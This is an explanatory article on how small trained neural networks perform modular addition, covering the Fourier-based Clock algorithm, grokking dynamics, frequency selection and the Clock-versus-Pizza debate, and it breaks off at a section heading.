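# How addition split into distinct mechanisms in trained neural networks

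## What it means for a network to add, and for two networks to add differently

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. With enough training, a network may add correctly even though no programmer wrote it a rule for adding. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such rules from the weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

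Researchers in this field often use addition as a test case. The answers are easy to check, but they have reported several different procedures that networks use to produce those answers. Comparing the reports requires shared terms, starting with a definition of "addition".

### Ordinary and modular addition

In ordinary addition, 36 + 59 = 95. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed whole number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 5 ≡ 2 (mod 12). For a modulus P, the inputs a and b and the answer c all lie between 0 and P − 1.

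Ordinary sums can grow without limit, but addition with a modulus of P has only P × P possible questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used P = 113 in its main experiment, which gives 12,769 questions. Ordinary and modular addition give the same answer whenever the ordinary sum is below the modulus, so 3 + 4 is 7 on a clock as well as on paper. The last digit of any ordinary sum is also a modular sum, with modulus 10. In 36 + 59 = 95, for example, the final 5 is 6 + 9 modulo 10.

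### From two symbols to an answer

Researchers studying how networks add have often examined transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes its input as a row of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues used three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and read the answer at the position of the equals sign. Suppose such a network has learned clock arithmetic and receives "9 5 =".

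The network first uses an embedding, a table that assigns each token its own list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of entries long, so 9 always enters the network as the same list. Another list marks the token's position in the input. Both lists go into what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a running total kept separately for each token position. The stream does no processing itself; each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

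Attention layers move information between positions. At the start, the position of the equals sign holds no information about 9 or 5. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head transforms information from some positions and copies it to others, in proportions that depend on the contents of those positions. Afterwards, the position of the equals sign holds a mix of information from both numbers.

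The feed-forward layer, usually abbreviated MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries at that position and passes the result through a fixed function with a bend in it, commonly one that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the bend, the layer could only scale and sum, which cannot make a total wrap round from 11 to 0.

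The last step, the unembedding, converts the final list at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The clock network has twelve logits, and if it has learned its task, the logit for 2 is the highest. A large language model has a far bigger vocabulary and repeats attention and MLP layers many times, but it gets from symbols to logits by the same route.

### Numbers as angles

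Training can encode the number 9 in many ways, but a circle is a natural choice for modular addition. Suppose 0 is at angle zero and the other numbers are spaced evenly around the circle. With modulus 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees. This is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12.

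A network can hold such a point as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, the number n has coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn), where

w = 2πk/P.

The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the point goes round the circle as n runs from zero to the modulus. At frequency 5 on the clock, each step is 150 degrees. The number 9 lands at 270 degrees after three full turns, and 5 lands at 30 degrees. These angles add up to 300 degrees, which is where 2, the sum of 9 and 5 on the clock, also lands. Adding angles works in this way at any frequency, but some frequencies put different numbers in the same place. At frequency 2, both 2 and 8 land at 120 degrees, so that circle alone cannot distinguish them. With a prime modulus such as 113, this does not happen at any frequency from 1 to 112.

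Adding the coordinates of two points gives a different result from adding their angles. At frequency 1, adding the coordinates of 9 and 5 gives a point in the direction of 210 degrees. That is the angle of 7, which is halfway between the two inputs and far from the correct answer, 2. A network that stores numbers as points on a circle therefore still needs a way to compute the answer from two points.

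In an embedding with hundreds of entries per number, a circle is invisible to the eye. The usual instrument for finding one is the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of P values as a sum of waves:

f(n) = α₀ + Σₖ [αₖ cos(2πkn/P) + βₖ sin(2πkn/P)].

The quantity √(αₖ² + βₖ²) measures how much of frequency k the list contains. Suppose the first entry of the embedding is 1, 0, −1, 0 for the numbers 0 to 3 and repeats that pattern up to 11. The pattern completes three cycles in twelve numbers, so the transform returns a single spike at frequency 3. Random values would give a low, uneven spread over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues transformed every entry of their network's embedding this way and combined the results at each frequency. For a modulus of P = 113, they needed to plot only 56 frequencies, because going round k times forwards visits the same points as going round P − k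 times backwards.

A few tall spikes are good evidence that the embedding arranges numbers in waves, but they don't show whether the later layers use those waves.

### One function, many algorithms

People can add 36 and 59 in more than one way. A child who works in columns adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. A shopkeeper may notice that 59 is one less than 60, add 36 and 60 to get 96, and take away 1.

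Both methods give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so they compute the same function, but they are different algorithms, meaning different sequences of steps. The shopkeeper gets 96 and then takes away 1, without carrying, whereas the child carries a 1 and never gets 96. The mistakes differ too, since a child who forgets the carry gets 85, while a shopkeeper who forgets to take away 1 gets 96.

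Marr (1982), a vision scientist whose account of explanation became a standard one in cognitive science, made the same distinction with a cash register, which can be explained at three levels. The first level is what the machine computes and why. It computes addition, because the rules for combining prices are the rules of addition. The second is how it represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to combine them, and the third is what physical parts carry out that algorithm. The choices at each level are fairly independent, so a child adding in columns may be using the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors. But the representation constrains the algorithm, and column addition is impractical with Roman numerals. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, add that the algorithmic level picks out a pattern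 of organisation that can recur in machines built from quite different parts.

A network's function is the table that pairs each question with an answer. Its algorithm might be "turn each number into an angle and add the angles". Its implementation is the particular set of weights, neurons and attention heads that does this. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same task will almost always differ in implementation. Saying that they *add differently* means that their algorithms differ.

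*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation. A programmer chooses an algorithm and then writes code for it, so there is an independent record of what the code was meant to do. Researchers studying a trained network have only its weights and its activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network during a run. They must judge which details belong to the algorithm and which are incidental, and competent researchers can disagree.

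### Phenomenon and mechanism

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from the phenomena that scientific theories explain. Repeated thermometer readings of melting lead are data, and they scatter a little for reasons that include the purity of the sample and the attention of the observer. The phenomenon, which a theory of molecular structure might explain, is that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. Woodward (1989) describes phenomena as "relatively stable and general features of the world". For a network, the data are the individual answers it gave, and one phenomenon is that it gives the right remainder for every pair of numbers.

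A mechanism is what produces the phenomenon. The best-known definition, from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), is "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Their examples come from biology, such as one nerve cell releasing molecules that cross a gap and bind to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most philosophers in this area now share a looser definition, in which the organised parts and activities need only be responsible for the phenomenon. In a transformer, the parts include attention heads, neurons and directions in the residual stream, and their activities are reading, combining and writing information. A mechanism in this sense includes both the algorithm and the parts that carry it out.

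Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. For example, a neuron that affects only the hundreds digit is part of the mechanism for getting the whole sum right, but not part of the mechanism for getting the last digit right. Researchers therefore need at least a draft description of the phenomenon before they can say what they are looking for inside the network.

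That description seemed easy to supply for addition, which has an exact definition and one right answer to every question. Marr gave four rules for combining prices: buying nothing adds nothing to the bill, the order of the items makes no difference, sorting them into separate piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its cost. These rules hold whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary form. Marr concluded that they define addition uniquely, which is slightly too strong, because clock arithmetic also obeys all four. On a clock, going forward four hours and then eight brings the hand back to where it began, so 8 cancels 4. Still, the function is fully specified once someone has said which numbers and which modulus they mean.

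Two networks that answer every addition question correctly cannot be told apart by their answers. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, success at an input-output task does not show how a network carries it out, though it was natural to treat "the network adds" as one fact with one explanation. They do not dismiss behaviour as evidence, since errors and odd results in edge cases can be signatures of a particular algorithm, as 85 and 96 are for the child and the shopkeeper. Marr had observed something similar in human vision, where different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Whether a difference in mechanism should also change the description of the phenomenon is a separate and more contested question.

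### Tools for looking inside

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a direction or unit in the network that responds to one property, such as "this number ends in 6". A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the methods for finding them into those that only observe the network and those that intervene on it.

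Principal component analysis takes a large set of activations, such as the internal lists for the numbers 0 to 99, and finds the few directions along which they vary most. Plotting the numbers along two of those directions can reveal a circle hidden among hundreds of dimensions. Like the Fourier transform, the method is observational, so it does not prove that the network uses the structure in the plot.

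To test this by ablation, an experimenter overwrites some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and checks whether the network still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can make an important component look unused when either of two components is enough for the right answer, because removing only one changes little or nothing.

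Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves an internal state, and pastes it into a run on a second input that differs in one way. For example, the experimenter might save a state from "36 + 52 =" and paste it into "36 + 59 =". If the answer changes from 95 to 88, the pasted state carried information about the second number. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of pasting matters. Pasting a state from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the state it replaces was *necessary*.

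In steering, an experimenter adds a chosen direction to a network's activations during a run and records how the output changes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), this is among the most direct ways to test whether a feature influences behaviour or is only correlated with it. The experimenter can get the direction by subtracting the activations for one kind of input from those for another.

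Experimenters often patch one place in a network at a time, but the effect of a change in one place may depend on the state of another. This weakness is particularly relevant to addition, where the result depends on how two inputs combine. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared single patches with simultaneous patches at two sites in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection between the sites was more than ten times as visible under the simultaneous patch.

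## A small transformer that learned modular addition with waves

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues published the first detailed account of how a trained network performs modular addition. They worked backwards from the weights of a small transformer and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Most later work on the subject starts from their description, including work that disputes parts of it.

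### The network and its late jump in accuracy

The transformer had a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each of the 113 numbers had an embedding of 128 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible questions, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

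The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. It had memorised its examples without finding a rule, and it stayed that way for thousands of epochs. Then, around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in transformers trained on several small mathematical tasks.

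### The algorithm, step by step

The embedding first places the inputs a and b on circles at a handful of frequencies. For each frequency w = 2πk/113, it represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).

Adding these coordinates would give the wrong angle, so the network multiplies them instead and combines the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

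sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The left-hand sides are the coordinates of the point whose angle is the sum of the two input angles. On a clock, at frequency 1, the number 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, while 5 has cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. The point with those coordinates is at 60 degrees, the position of 2, which is the right answer. In the transformer, the attention heads and the MLP each do part of this step.

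The network then needs a score for every candidate answer c, which a third identity supplies:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the inputs, so the network can store them as fixed weights in its final layers and then only has to scale and add. When c is the right remainder, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and the score is 1. On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

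Finally, the network adds up the scores from its different frequencies, giving each frequency k some weight αₖ:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Nanda and colleagues named this procedure Fourier multiplication. Most researchers now call it the Clock algorithm to distinguish it from a proposed alternative called Pizza, although some have since argued that the two are the same algorithm.

### Why one frequency is not enough

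With a modulus of 113, neighbouring places on the circle are about 3.2 degrees apart. At any frequency, some wrong answer lies one place away from the right one and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The right answer scores 1, which is only about 0.0015 higher.

The sum 60 + 80 = 140 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the wrong answers that score closest to 27 are 19 and 35. Both are eight away from 27, and 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn. At a different frequency, the correct answer scores highest by an equally small margin, but the closest wrong answers are different. The numbers 19 and 35 fall almost opposite 27 at frequency 35 and score −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies eliminates them. The best wrong answers are then 11 and 43, each 16 away from 27, which score 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35.

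The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table adds them one at a time with equal weights, which simplifies what the network does.

| Frequencies added together | Score of 27 | Best wrong answers | Their score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 19 and 35 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 11 and 43 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 3 | 82 and 85 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 4 | 11 and 43 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
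| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 11 and 43 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

The fourth frequency adds little because it also places 11 and 43 close to 27. The fifth places them far from 27 and more than triples the gap.

The network exponentiates its scores to turn them into probabilities, so a gap of g makes the right answer eᵍ times as probable as its rival. A small gap therefore barely favors the right answer. With frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to make 27 ten times as probable as 35, but with all five frequencies it would not need to enlarge them. Larger scores require larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

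In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed networks of 128 neurons for a modulus of 23 and measured how the loss changed with the number of frequencies. The loss is the error that training reduces, and it is close to zero when a network is confident and right. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four, and to 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven that the modulus allows.

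### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues first took a Fourier transform of the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention patterns and the neurons they plotted were also periodic in the two inputs. They then checked each step of the algorithm to find out whether the network used these waves to add.

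They looked first at the weights that connect the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the algorithm is right, these weights should consist of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency. Ten waves did reproduce them, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size. Each wave also reads a particular weighted combination of neurons, which should equal cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms in that combination were

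44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The angle-sum identity requires equal coefficients with opposite signs, and these differ in size by about 2%. The predicted formula explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across input pairs for all ten combinations. The training data contain no trigonometry, so such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The network produces about 1.4 million final scores, or logits, over all possible questions. The sum of five cosines, with only the five weights αₖ to adjust, accounted for 95% of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

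A good fit could still miss something that the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The results were similar one step earlier, at the neurons, where keeping only the ten combinations that the algorithm uses halved the loss. Deleting those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (4.73). The waves are therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's accuracy, and whatever else it computes makes its answers slightly worse.

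Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same algorithm with other frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay had learned some version of Fourier multiplication.

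The cosine formula fit some networks less well than others. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, it accounted for only 64% of the variance in the logits. The fit was also weaker in some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and the embeddings of the dropout networks were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The evidence for how the main network works is much stronger than the evidence that all of these networks work in exactly the same way.

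### How the neurons multiply

The algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a neuron cannot multiply its inputs directly. Attention supplies some of the products. A head multiplies the share of attention it gives to a position by the information it copies from there, and in this network both varied as waves. Two of the four heads formed products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly strengthened the signal at all five frequencies. The MLP had to form the remaining products. The 2023 analysis described the output of the MLP's neurons more fully than it explained how they multiply.

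He and colleagues explained it for a simpler network with no attention, a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron weights the number n by cos(wn + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave along, so for inputs a and b it receives the total x = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ). Squaring x would produce the required product, since (p + q)² contains 2pq. The neurons instead output max(x, 0), which equals x/2 + |x|/2. When the phases are evenly spread, the x/2 terms cancel across the network, leaving the |x|/2 terms. |x| resembles x² in that both are the same for x and −x.

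To test this idea, He and colleagues swapped the neurons' response function *after* training. With |x| or x², the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, which treat positive and negative totals differently, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

For a neuron that squares, they derived its contribution to the score of c, apart from a constant:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

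The first term in the brackets is the score that the algorithm needs. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel across many neurons that share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. He and colleagues call this majority voting, because each neuron is unreliable alone but their errors differ.

The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel, and it has no counterpart in the 2023 formula. Multiplying it by the first term gives

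½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

Summing this over all frequencies produces a peak at the right answer and false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high. For 60 + 80 with modulus 113, the false peaks would be at 7 and 47. The right answer still has the highest score, but this network's scores are not quite the same as the ideal algorithm's.

The waves need not be smooth either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found that the input weights in networks of this simpler kind, with a modulus of 97, were close to square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one. The neurons still matched the algorithm in frequency and phase. Square waves appeared only with the standard max(x, 0) response. When Swaroop built networks by hand with that response, those with square input waves were slightly more accurate than those with cosines.

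### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished transformer used, they could look for them earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network keeps only those key frequencies, so it falls as the wave circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after those frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

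In the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, because the network was memorising answers and not yet using the frequencies it later relied on. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the wave circuit. Nanda and colleagues call this stage circuit formation. In the cleanup stage, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss dropped suddenly. Accuracy therefore jumped after the circuit had formed, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

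Their explanation is that memorising takes more weight for every extra example, whereas the wave circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are, so weight decay favours the circuit once there are enough examples. Their other runs fit this account. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked, those trained on 60% or more generalised without a delay, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, no network grokked. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues later developed the idea into a theory of competition between the two circuits. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

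He and colleagues divide the process differently. They trained their network on 75% of the pairs, and by the end of memorisation it scored about 70% on the test pairs. The network's design makes the order of the inputs irrelevant, so it could answer 5 + 9 if it had trained on 9 + 5, but it failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders. Its weights then kept growing while the test loss fell sharply, and shrank only in a slow final stage. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. The two networks differ in design, modulus and amount of data, so neither sequence is likely to hold for every network that groks.

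Swaroop's results suggest that the structure can appear even earlier. Swaroop saved each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training examples but got essentially every unseen pair wrong. Swaroop then built a new network from perfect waves, keeping only the strongest frequency and the wave phases of each original neuron. The new network answered 85% of the unseen pairs correctly. The effect was larger in networks that never generalised because 30% of their training labels were wrong. They ended at 0.4% accuracy, while their rebuilt versions reached 95.8%. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the information must have come from the trained networks.

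This does not mean that the networks were already adding with waves, because Swaroop supplied the form of the algorithm and gave every neuron the same strength. When the rebuilt networks instead kept the strengths and offsets learned by that early point, their accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The networks had the right frequencies and phases before grokking, but had not yet balanced them well enough to use them.

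### Where the frequencies come from

The frequencies differed from one run to the next even when only the random starting weights had changed. He and colleagues traced this to the individual neuron. A random list of weights contains a little of every frequency, so each neuron starts as a mixture, yet it ends with a single dominant frequency. While the weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently of one another. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the neuron's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase, which the formula for a squaring neuron requires to be equal. Then, approximately,

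dα/dt = 2P αβ cos D and dβ/dt = P α² cos D.

Growth is faster when α and β are already large and when D is close to zero, and D shrinks towards zero as training proceeds. A frequency with a small early advantage therefore pulls further ahead. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets. They prove that when neurons square their input and start with every frequency at equal strength, the frequency with the smallest mismatch very probably wins. In their experiments, a larger starting strength also helped a frequency win.

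Their analysis starts from waves, so it doesn't explain why training favours them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. For a fixed a, the table of correct answers shifts every b along by a places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the early training updates act on each frequency separately. Waves are the only patterns that all of these shifts preserve in this way.

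Wang and colleagues also found that weight decay acts as a threshold. Most neurons shrank to almost nothing, and those that grew were dominated by one frequency. The team trained networks on data with 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network learned the wrong labels along with the right ones and failed on unseen pairs. With moderate weight decay, it generalised without learning the wrong labels, and with twice that amount it failed to learn.

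Training alone does not guarantee that a neuron settles on one frequency, however. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considered a network with a single standard neuron and no weight decay. For some starting weights, the neuron stops responding to any input and its weights freeze with every frequency at equal strength. For others, it stays active but memorises one entry of the addition table. Such starting weights occur with positive probability. A single neuron could never learn the whole task, and Memana's result does not contradict the proof for squaring neurons.

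Competition within neurons also doesn't explain how many frequencies a network uses. The transformer's 512 neurons ended up with five of a possible 56 frequencies. He and colleagues' neurons covered all eleven possible frequencies, and Swaroop's were spread roughly evenly over 48. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread in two-layer networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition. One plausible reason for the difference is that the transformer's neurons all read from the same 128-entry embedding, so the frequencies have to share limited space, whereas each neuron in the simpler networks has its own weight for every number. The training method also has an effect. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, with a modulus of 31, changing the rule for updating the weights produced a network that relied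 on more frequencies.

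## Clock and Pizza: two procedures reported for the same task

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, attention computed some of the products that the Clock algorithm needs. To test what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained some transformers with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant. Both kinds learned to add perfectly and could place the numbers on circles, but according to Zhong and colleagues, the two kinds used different algorithms to combine the points on those circles.

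### Two networks that differ only in attention

Zhong and colleagues examined two example networks in detail. Both add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs. Each has one layer, 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Training ran for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the pairs, with strong weight decay.

Model B has ordinary attention and resembles the network of Nanda and colleagues. In Model A, every head gives both numbers the same fixed share of attention, whatever the numbers are, so the attention layer can only scale and add. Its MLP receives the two embeddings already summed, plus an extra copy of the second number's embedding, so any multiplication has to happen after the sum.

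Principal component analysis showed several circles with different frequencies in each embedding, so the embeddings do not indicate that the two models work differently.

### Adding 10 and 3 on a dial

A 12-hour dial illustrates the proposed difference. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of 10 and 3. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. To find that point with the angle-sum identities, a network has to multiply the coordinates of 10 by those of 3.

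The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint, (0.25, 0.067), lies inside the circle, 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

Two more identities from school trigonometry explain why this works for other pairs:

½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½[sin(wa) + sin(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

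The midpoint therefore lies at half the sum of the two angles, or directly opposite if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of that cosine. For 10 and 3, half the sum is 195 degrees, but the midpoint is at 15 degrees. This doesn't affect the result, because doubling the angle turns the 180-degree difference into a full turn.

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For the answer 1, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15 degrees, near the rim, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, equally near the rim on the opposite side. The midpoint of 4 and 9 is also at 195 degrees, but close to the centre. The twelve possible answers give twelve such lines, 15 degrees apart. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, which gave the Pizza algorithm its name.

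Both algorithms end by scoring every candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For any one pair of inputs, the extra factor in the Pizza formula is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not change the candidates' ranking. It does shrink the gaps between their scores, by an amount that depends on the pair. He et al. later derived a squared version of this factor for neurons that square their input.

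### Opposite numbers and companion circles

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the dial. For example, 1 and 7 are at 30 and 210 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint, so the midpoint can't distinguish the three sums, which are 8, 10 and 0. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness because it adds the angles, and 30 + 210 = 240 degrees is the position of 8.

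With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For 5 + 15 = 20, the two inputs are nearly opposite at frequency 3, and the extra factor is only 0.027. The right answer still has the highest score in exact arithmetic, but its lead is so small that slight irregularities in the network can hide it. The factor is 0.13 at frequency 44 and 0.93 at frequency 17, where the two inputs sit close together, so the frequency 17 circle can identify the answer.

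Zhong and colleagues checked this compensation by deleting everything from the embedding except chosen circles. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of all questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs, and with three circles it reached 100%.

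Model A also had a more specific remedy. Each of its main circles had a companion with twice the frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers become neighbours. On the dial, the frequency-2 circle puts both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees, so their midpoint is on the rim. The network favours the answer opposite that midpoint, at 240 degrees on the original circle, which is 8, the right answer. For 2 and 8, the companion's midpoint is at 120 degrees and the answer opposite is 10, which is also right.

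In general, the companion adds a score proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The companion raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are opposite, because −cos(w(a − b)) is then 1. For close neighbours the value is nearly −1, so the companion lowers that score, though the main circle is strongest there. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each companion, this formula explained between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the scores.

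The companions were useful mainly during training. After 600 epochs, removing the companion from a constant-attention network lowered its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained Model A, removing all three companions lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, and the companions alone achieved 16.7%. The 99.7% exceeds the 91.4% for three circles alone, presumably because this deletion left the rest of the embedding in place. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for the weakness of the main circles, and that weight decay then shrinks them.

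### Doubling an angle with absolute values

Averaging is easy for a network, but doubling an angle is not a matter of scaling and adding. One way around it would be to measure how far the midpoint lies along each answer's line and ignore the sign. Zhong and colleagues rarely observed this in trained networks. They propose that the MLP instead relies on an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

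The two sides agree exactly at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where both equal 1, 0 and −1 respectively. They differ between those angles. At 15 degrees, for example, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.87. Two standard neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately the midpoint's length times the cosine of the doubled angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine, with the same scaling, as approximately (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 10 and 3, these formulas give 0.183 and 0.095, a point at about 27 degrees. The exact answer is at 30 degrees and the nearest wrong answers are at 0 and 60, so the approximation still selects 1.

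Trained networks use more terms than this. Zhong and colleagues examined a related network with two hidden layers and no attention. One of its circles used 44 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they calculated these neurons' combined output at points around a full circle, it closely followed the cosine of twice the angle. Removing the second hidden layer's nonlinearity left the accuracy at 100% and slightly reduced the loss, so the network did not need it.

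### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

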